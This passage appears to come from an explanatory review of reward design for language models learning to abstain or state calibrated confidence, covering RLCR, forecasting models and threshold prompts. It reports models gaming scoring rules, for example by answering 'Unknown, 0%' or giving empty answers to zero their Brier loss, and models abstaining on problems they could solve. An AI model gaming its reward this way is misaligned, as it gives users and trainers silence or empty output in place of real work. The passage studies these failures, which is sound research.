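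Bottman and Oblomkov attribute such escapes to two competing effects of training. It makes attempts rarer but also more accurate, and the model recovers if accuracy passes the threshold before the attempts stop. Their best evidence comes from logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The safe reply there was an unproved "yes", which always earned some reward, rather than "I don't know". A "no" earned more, but only with correct supporting work. In a control version, "no" was rewarded at random, as often as the original model's work had been correct, so improving earned nothing. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with checked work survived and two ended between survival and collapse, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't run this control for abstention.

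Mohamadi and colleagues saw what looks like the same race. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it permanently stopped answering. The length limit may have contributed. A reply that ran over it received half the penalty for a wrong answer. At the start, about 90% of the model's attempts at hard puzzles ran over, so with a penalty of 20 it usually lost 10 points just for trying one.

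Forecasting questions that ask for a name seem especially prone to collapse, because even a good forecaster's best guess is often more likely to be wrong than right. In those cases, silence would score higher on average if a correct answer scores 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −1. The next section covers forecasting models that learned to answer "Unknown".

Models can also fail by never abstaining. On open-ended maths problems, Granite originally replied "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would have contained an abstention to reinforce. After Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained at all, though its share of correct answers rose from about 50% to 66%.

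### Do models give up on hard questions?

Models rewarded for saying "I don't know" attempt fewer hard problems. In the islander puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. The model trained without a penalty answered every puzzle and was wrong about 16% of the time. A third of the puzzles were hard, so even if all its errors were on those, it solved about half of them.

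This doesn't prove that the silent models had failed to learn. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should abstain when the threshold is 91%. The main results of all these experiments come from models that were free to abstain, so they don't show whether a model withheld a correct answer or never found it. The direct test would be to require the model to answer every question after training, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained to answer everything. Some of the figures do narrow the possibilities.

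Mohamadi and colleagues tried asking again whenever a model abstained. The islander model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of puzzles on the first try. With up to 64 tries it solved 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so it could evidently solve most of the puzzles it had first skipped. On competition maths, allowing up to 16 tries raised the score of the model trained with the same penalty from 87.6% to 90.3%. The model trained without a penalty reached 91.1% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, so the two seem about equally skilled. A small penalty, at least, doesn't appear to have reduced learning much. The check is imperfect because the model still chose which attempt to submit. It also doesn't show how learning was affected at a penalty of 10, where the model had far less practice on hard problems.

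A model that is right on 40% of questions and silent on 10% could have scored at most 50% by answering everything. Jha and colleagues gave Granite a round of supervised training on maths before the reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the target answer for every problem it had got wrong. When silence then earned −0.95, the model was right on 25.2% of problems and silent on 5.4%, so it could have scored at most 30.6%. The original model had scored 49.6%, so silence can't explain the whole drop, and Granite had lost real skill. The supervised round is the likely cause, since reinforcement learning alone had improved its maths.

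### Ways to limit needless silence

Supervised training on examples of "I don't know" is still the obvious fix for a model that never abstains, since it gives reinforcement learning some abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had more success when they chose the examples at random, replacing 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, Granite answered 35% of the maths problems correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They point out that this is half the original model's errors. But reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong, so adding the supervised training first reduced correct answers by 31 percentage points and errors by only 8.

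Supervised training to say "I don't know" can also make a model abstain too often on other subjects. Wei and colleagues used supervised training alone to teach one model to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. It then abstained on 91% of school maths problems and got 2% right. Their model trained with the three-outcome reward, also on factual questions, abstained on 3% of the maths problems and got 85% right.

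*Abstain-R1* trains a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable maths problems, and the full version takes away a point whenever the model says "I don't know" to an answerable one. With this penalty, the model abstained on 20.4% of answerable test questions, down from 36.2% without it, and the share it got right rose from 46.1% to 57.2%. However, the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82.4% to 68.1%.

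Accuracy on the answerable questions the model attempted was 72% with and without the penalty. The penalty made the model answer more questions, but no better or worse at choosing which ones to answer. Even the penalised model abstained on answerable questions far more often than a model trained only on answerable problems. That model abstained on 0.5% of answerable problems and got 67.5% right, but it declined only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

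On an answerable question, this reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining, so a model that knows the question has an answer should always guess, however unsure it is. The model only has to judge whether the question is faulty. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a problem if the problem is sound, and could explain the fault if there is one, which earns a full point. It should then abstain only when the chance of a fault exceeds 52%, compared with 9% if abstaining on a sound problem scored 0. This is a sensible way to train a model to spot missing information, but a forecaster trained on it would learn to guess on any well-posed question instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

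A fairer rule would penalize the model for saying "I don't know" only when it knows the answer, which requires the trainer to find out what it knows. Wei and colleagues gave their model a full point for saying "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times. Adding this rule to the three-outcome reward lowered the model's score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which described what the model knew before training and became outdated as it learned.

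Bottman and Oblomkov suggest changing the reward over time instead. On their harder logic puzzles, they first rewarded a model only for correct supporting work, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a reward under which the original model's rate of honest answers had fallen to between 4% and 15%. The better-trained model's rate stayed at or above 67% in all three runs. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it once the model's accuracy is above the intended threshold, but they tested the schedule only on the logic puzzles.

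A trainer can also pass a question to a less cautious model when a cautious one abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, then to the next most cautious if it abstained, and so on down to the model trained with no penalty. The chain got 90.0% of problems right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.6 models per problem. Without the last model, it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered.

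## What happens when a model must put a probability on every forecast?

A trainer who wants neither bluffing nor silence can require a probability with every answer, such as "Svyrydenko, 30%", and score both the answer and the probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

### The RLCR reward

The model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on its stated probability q. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The forecast "Svyrydenko, 70%" would earn 0.91 if she got the job and −0.49 if she didn't. At 100% the rewards would be 1 and −1, and at 0% both would be 0.

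Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. First, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. This holds because the Brier score is proper and the point for correctness doesn't depend on q. Second, among honest reports, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. An honest report gets p points for correctness on average and loses p(1 − p) to the Brier loss, which leaves p², and p² rises with p.

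The second result needs a proof because the Brier loss alone has the opposite effect. Asked who will become prime minister of Ukraine, a model can answer "Napoleon, 0%" and get a Brier loss of zero, while any guess it is unsure of has a higher loss. This loophole exists because the model chooses the statement that its probability refers to. On a yes/no question, the questioner chooses the statement, so a forecast of 0% is a bold claim that the event won't happen.

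### What the reward did to calibration

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. They trained another copy in the usual way, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

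The table reports *expected calibration error*. The researchers sort answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs. The last two columns average over six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
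|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone was nearly always 90% to 100% confident but was right 63% of the time, giving it a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR cut that error to 0.03 while losing less than 1 point of accuracy, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

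The comparison is a little unfair because the correctness-only model had no practice at stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues only asked it for a number at the end of each test answer. When they also asked it to write out its doubts first, as the RLCR model does, its error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09 when they told it to skip that step. So most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt.

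The results are weaker on tests other than HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the RLCR model got 12% of answers right and had a calibration error of 0.34. On a test of common sense, it got 91% right but had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model's error was low because it was nearly certain of every answer and about nine in ten were right, not because it had become better at judging its answers. The gain also depends on the starting model. With the newer Qwen3 8B, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

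One SimpleQA question asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, after noting in its analysis that this was not a well-known figure in the field. That is much better than 100%, but it is still too high for an unsupported name, and it doesn't help a reader who sees only the name. "I don't know" would have been more useful, but the format did not allow it.

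### A direct comparison with learning to abstain

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. They then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Most experiments with three-outcome rewards lack this direct test.

It got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, the same as the RLCR model. These accuracy figures show no sign of the harm Damani and colleagues worry about, which is that rewarding abstention deprives a model of practice on hard questions. That harm might have appeared with a higher threshold or harder questions.

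The difference was in calibration, where the abstention-trained model's error was 0.31. Its training gave it no reason to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%, since both are above the threshold. It had also never practised putting a number on its confidence, which again favours RLCR.

Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding calibration alone, by taking the model already trained for correctness and continuing with only the Brier loss. It soon gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero. When they applied the loss only to the part of the reply that discusses and states the confidence, and not to the answer, accuracy held at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. But the model was then rather like Ruth, who was perfectly calibrated and gave the same forecast every day, because its confidence hardly distinguished right answers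 from wrong ones. Given one of each, it assigned the right one higher confidence about 53% of the time, against 69% for RLCR.

### When a wrong answer pays best

RLCR avoids this collapse because the Brier loss never exceeds 1, which is also the size of the bonus for a correct answer. A correct answer therefore never receives a lower reward than a wrong one, whatever probability the model states.

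The logarithmic score has no such limit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln(q) and a wrong answer earns ln(1 − q). A model that gives an answer at 1% loses 0.01 if the answer is wrong and 3.61 if it is right. An honest guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31. An honest guess needs about a 65% chance of being right to break even, while "Napoleon, 0%" always scores zero.

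Damani and colleagues checked this with a lottery. They showed a model up to five draws from a set of five numbers with unknown odds and asked it to predict the next one. They also said it could reply −1 with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. With the logarithmic reward, it replied −1 almost every time. With the Brier reward, it kept predicting, got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic reward caused no collapse, with accuracy of 59.5% and a calibration error of 0.07, both only slightly worse than with RLCR.

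Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find collapses on ordinary datasets, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. One of the rewards in their results table doubles the usual Brier loss, so an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The figures below are the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, and on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

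| Reward | DeepMath, easier problems | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier loss | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with the logarithmic score | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier loss reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. That fits the theory, since deliberate errors are most advantageous on hard questions. Some of the collapsed models had converged on the answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

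The theory doesn't predict every case. On another maths dataset, BigMath, the model trained with the doubled loss got 32% of the hardest problems right, about as many as the model trained for correctness alone. It would probably have received a higher reward by giving up on many of them. A model can learn the behaviour with the highest reward only if it happens to try it during training. Tan and colleagues don't establish when a model will do so.

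### "Unknown, 0%"

Chandak and colleagues ran into a subtler form of the problem with the RLCR reward itself. They trained their forecaster, OpenForecaster, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 of their news questions. A reply that lacked an answer or a probability lost a point. They compared three rewards. The first gave 1 point for a correct answer. The second, which they call the Brier score, gave 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same as RLCR's reward. The third was the sum of the first two.

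Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that it would have had a better Brier score by putting 0% on every forecast. With RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% with the third reward. The model trained with the third reward also got more questions right than with either of the others, and its Brier score was as good as with RLCR's.

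According to the theorem, a model with RLCR's reward should never prefer "Unknown", because a guess with probability p of being right earns p² more than silence on average, and p² is above zero whenever p is. But p² is very small when p is small. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 points more than silence. With the extra point for correctness, the advantage becomes p + p², which is 0.0525 points for the same guess, or 21 times as much. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its honest probability.

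The margin of 0.0025 also assumes that the model states exactly 5%. If it states a different probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is positive only if q is less than twice p. A model that says 15% when its chance is 5% loses 0.0075 points on average, so it would do better to answer "Unknown". With the extra point, it gains 0.0425 on average, and guessing would still earn more than "Unknown" if it said 25%. Models tend to start out overconfident, so under RLCR's reward they may learn to stop guessing on hard questions before they learn to guess with suitably low probabilities.

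The size of the reward matters in GRPO too. Suppose a group of eight replies contains one correct guess at 5% and seven replies of "Unknown, 0%". Under RLCR's reward, the correct guess scores 0.085 above the group's average, and with the extra point it scores 0.96 above. (Dividing by the standard deviation would have made the two equal.)

The rewards in this family differ only in λ, the number of points a correct answer earns before the trainer subtracts the Brier loss. An answer given with honest confidence p earns p² − (1 − λ)p on average. "Unknown, 0%" earns zero in every row of the table.

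| Points for a correct answer | Guess with a 5% chance | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier loss alone) | −0.0475 | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 (same incentives as the doubled Brier loss) | −0.0225 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 (RLCR) | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 2 (OpenForecaster) | 0.0525 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

When λ is below 1, an honest guess is worth making only if p is above 1 − λ, so a format that was supposed to have no confidence threshold has one after all. RLCR uses the smallest bonus that removes the threshold completely, so its reward is very flat for unlikely answers. This flatness mattered little on HotpotQA, where the model correctly answered 44% of questions like those it was trained on and a typical guess was worth making. News forecasting is harder. Even after training, OpenForecaster correctly answered only about a third of its 302 test questions.

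"Unknown, 0%" is an honest and perfectly calibrated reply. The user loses almost nothing by getting it instead of a guess at 5%, which fits the finding that both rewards led to equally good Brier scores. Replacing "Unknown" with guesses at 5% in 36% of samples would raise the average score by only 0.0009.

A model that answers "Unknown" loses practice at forecasting, and Chandak and colleagues credit the extra point with restoring it. This is the natural explanation for the higher accuracy, but some of the gain must come from guessing itself, since answering "Unknown" rules out being right by chance. Requiring the "Unknown" model to give its best guesses would show how much more the other model had learned.

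A trainer can have the model practise putting a probability on every forecast and add the option to abstain afterwards. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer whose probability is below 10% with "I do not know".

### Learning from how events turn out

A model can't avoid risk this way on yes/no forecasts, because the question fixes the statement and a forecast of 0% is as risky as one of 100%. Turtel and colleagues trained their Polymarket forecaster on such forecasts. The model had 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 110,000 resolved questions, according to *FutureWorld* by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

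Han and colleagues built a system that trains a model on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, the model searches the web and gives probabilities for about 500 events due the next day. The following evening, the system looks up the results, rewards each forecast with its negative Brier loss, and updates the model. A reply without a valid probability scores −1, as under Turtel and colleagues' rule, so the model can't improve its score by withholding a forecast.

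After eight days of this, three small open models had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions. On average, 36% of the questions had no retrievable result by the next evening, and the system discarded them, so the models couldn't learn from them. The models could also look up betting markets, so some of the improvement may have come from finding and copying good prices.

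In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. For each forecast, it searched a news archive limited to articles published by that date. Their Brier scores sum the squared errors over every possible outcome, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
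|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds on every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Both tests used events from March to May 2026. Asking for a forecast on several dates helped early forecasts most, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the result and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

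A model might forecast better because it finds better evidence or because it uses evidence better. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles found by the trained and untrained models, then had several models forecast from them without searching. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that the Brier reward targets most directly.

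These three projects are good evidence that models can learn to forecast when they must always give a probability. But none of the projects trained a comparison model that could decline to forecast, so they provide no evidence that models would learn less well if giving a probability were optional.

A yes/no outcome is also a weak training signal. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that chance plays a large part in the results and that a model can earn rewards without reasoning well. A model that misreads all its evidence will still get half of all evenly balanced yes/no questions right, but it will almost never guess correctly on an open-ended question such as who will become prime minister.

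Chandak and colleagues compared training on 20,000 questions that ask for a name or other short answer with training on 20,000 yes/no questions. Short-answer training raised the average reward on short-answer questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes/no training raised it only to 0.004. But yes/no questions were necessary for good results on yes/no forecasts, and a mixture gave the best balance. Asking for a short answer as well as a probability seems to teach the model more per question, provided the reward gives it a reason to keep guessing.

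Requiring a probability on every forecast also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster's consistency, for example by checking whether its probabilities for an event and for its opposite added up to 100%. By one measure, training made the forecasts more consistent on nine of ten such checks, but violations of the rule about opposites grew by 46%. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem when they sampled several answers to the same question. The RLCR model's confidence in the different answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, as it should when only one can be right, but the total was often higher on other datasets.

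### Why forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%

Every event either happens or doesn't, so the forecasts with the best possible score are always 0% or 100%. An honest forecaster avoids them because the loss is so large when they are wrong. Training that weakens this penalty will push forecasts to the extremes.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and half of a model's replies put it at 55% and half at 65%. If the event happens, the 65% replies have a Brier loss 0.08 lower than the others, which pushes the forecasts up. If it doesn't, the 55% replies have a loss 0.12 lower, which pushes the forecasts down. Over many such events, the upward push comes 60% of the time and the downward push 40%. Since 0.6 × 0.08 equals 0.4 × 0.12, the two cancel out and the forecasts stay around 60%.

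GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation makes the gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 equal, so both results push equally hard. The upward push still comes more often, so the forecasts rise. The same thing happens at 70% or 90%, because the division cancels the larger loss that should have held the forecasts back. In this simple case, the forecasts rise all the way to 100%, and forecasts for an event with a 40% chance fall to 0% in the same way.

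According to Ye and colleagues, Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that dividing by the standard deviation can make models overconfident about yes/no events that depend on chance. Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. Subtracting the group's average is harmless because it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly amounts to dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For the 60% event, with forecasts clustered around 60%, training would push the model towards about 69%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make the forecast probabilities more even or move probability from one outcome to another.

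Ye and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. With both rewards, the division made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, mostly by harming calibration. It did not significantly change how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. A trainer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because moving a forecast from 60% to 100% doesn't change which outcome is rated most likely.

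Faulty questions can also make a model overconfident. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' pipeline had selected contained the answer in their text. When they trained a model without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting. A model can be certain when the question contains the answer, and it may remain as certain on questions whose outcome is still unknown. Events that a model already knows about from earlier training pose a similar risk, which Ye and colleagues avoided by using only events after GLM-4.5-Air's release.

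The choice of proper reward also affects whether the remaining errors tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR's reward penalises a forecast 20 points too high as much, on average, as one 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues built other rewards that also favour honesty and best effort but penalise one kind of error more than the other. Across several models and datasets, harsher penalties for overconfidence generally produced less confident models.

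The most cautious reward in the range gives an answer stated with confidence q a score of q if it is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Adding up the abstention game's rewards over all thresholds produces this rule. It gives little incentive to guess on hard questions. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right gains on average only 0.0013 points over silence, about half as much as under RLCR. On the easier DeepMath problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 33% right with this reward, compared with 51% under RLCR. The weak incentive to guess may be part of the reason, though the two rewards led to similar accuracy on the other datasets.

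## Can a model follow a stated threshold for answering?

A model trained with a single penalty for errors learns one level of caution, but users need different levels for different questions. Someone answering a pub quiz question wants a best guess, while someone checking the load limit of a lift wants the model to abstain unless it is nearly certain. One model could serve both if it adjusted its caution to the stakes stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model, but its abstention rate hardly changed when they varied the stated penalty.

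Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose routinely testing models with *open rubric* questions, which state how errors and abstentions are scored. In their version, the prompt states the rule described earlier, under which an abstention earns t points, and instructs the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below t.

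### Why common benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as an error, which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even its grading scale may score a passable reply containing invented facts higher than an admission of ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still guess despite known ways to reduce guessing. Better knowledge won't remove the incentive, because some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, will remain unanswerable.

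Their example uses two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.)

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

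When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Guessing raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess. GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, but abstaining still lowered its score on the standard accuracy measure.

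### Four frontier models see the rule

Kalai and colleagues then gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more whenever the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, where an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, stating the rule also raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

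The models adjusted too little at the higher thresholds. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. This means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the 0.75 threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 0.9 threshold.

The experiment was mainly meant to show which kind of test would encourage a developer to reduce false answers. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. On ordinary questions this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the double check improved every model's score at every threshold. At a threshold of zero, however, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain there came from having a second try.

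Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold. A good open-rubric score therefore shows that a model can adjust to stated stakes, but not that it can judge the stakes itself.

### Another sense of "calibrated"

The same paper states that models that don't hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated", which seems to contradict its aim. The remark is about *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A pretrained model is calibrated in this sense if it produces certain kinds of text about as often as they occur in its training data.

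Suppose that when an obscure person's birthday comes up in the training text, a date follows 80% of the time and "I don't know" follows 20% of the time. A model that reproduces these proportions without having seen the right date will give a date 80% of the time, and nearly all its dates will be wrong. If later training makes it always answer "I don't know", it stops making errors but becomes poorly calibrated as an imitator of text, because its output no longer matches the text it learned from.

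It could still be perfectly calibrated in Dawid's sense. If asked for a best guess and a probability, it could name a date, give that date a 1 in 365 chance, and be right about one time in 365. The remark is therefore not an argument against training models to state accurate probabilities.

### Wording matters more than the number

Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' rule on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 versions in total from successive stages of training. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

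| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, naming "I abstain" as a possible reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But the high rate alone doesn't show that the models were following the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt named that reply and by 5.5 points when it didn't.

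The limited room to rise above 93% can't be the whole explanation, because four other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Flat abstention would also be correct for a model that gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, but those beliefs would have been much too pessimistic. When Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right, an average of 46% of the answers passed the 50% threshold, and 71% of those were right.

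Without the extra line, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs. A model that abstains at one threshold should also abstain at every higher one. The average rate of violations was 13.5%, but one version broke this rule on 40% of the questions.

These failures could arise because the models lack an accurate estimate of how likely they are to be right, or because they don't compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tried to separate the two explanations by supplying the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated that it had, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it. A model that followed the threshold would say yes at 0.5 and no at 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. This result is harder to interpret because some of them partly relied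 on their own assessment of the answer instead of the supplied figure. But Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46, and its abstention on real questions still rose by only 3.4 points. A model that can apply a threshold to a supplied probability may therefore still fail to apply it to its own answers.

Commercial models show some of the same rigidity. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would lose up to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models still answered nearly everything. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

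Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models multiple-choice maths questions with the correct option removed, so that abstaining was the only good reply. On questions it had reliably solved in their original form, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option about 13% of the time, whether the penalty for an error was half a point, one point or two. Removing the warning that every option might be wrong from the instructions raised this rate to 23.5%. The experiment is better evidence that wording matters than that penalty size doesn't, because a correct answer earned 4 points and the penalties therefore moved the threshold for answering only from 11% to 33%.

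### Why training on many thresholds failed at first

If models don't follow a stated threshold by default, the next step is to train them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, each with a randomly drawn threshold t stated in the prompt. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t).

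Even so, the model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold t stated in the prompt. It also abstained too often when t was zero, which made it less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise of learning so many thresholds at once.

He and colleagues found a more specific cause, GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation. The table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages one attempt in a group of eight replies when the other seven are abstentions.

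| Stated threshold | If correct, no division | If wrong, no division | If correct, with division | If wrong, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.875 | −0.097 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | +0.875 | −0.875 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 0.9 | +0.875 | −7.875 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

Without the division, a wrong attempt at a threshold of 0.9 counts nine times as much as a correct one. The pushes toward and away from answering therefore balance when an attempt has a 90% chance of being right, which matches the threshold. With the division, the two pushes are equal in size at every threshold, so they always balance at 50%. The model in effect trains at a threshold of 0.5, whatever threshold is in the prompt. That may be why Wu and colleagues' model was too cautious when the threshold was zero.

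The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the replies gets the higher one, the division turns the two rewards into

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

and t appears in neither. The size of the penalty therefore survives only in groups that contain a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group to 16 replies did not solve the problem.

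### The repair

He and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), drops the division but still subtracts the group's average. Errors now count in full, so a few questions with high thresholds could dominate training and make it unstable.

Their remedy is to multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number the trainer chooses:

- a correct answer earns (1 − t)^b;
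- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b − 1);
- an abstention earns 0.

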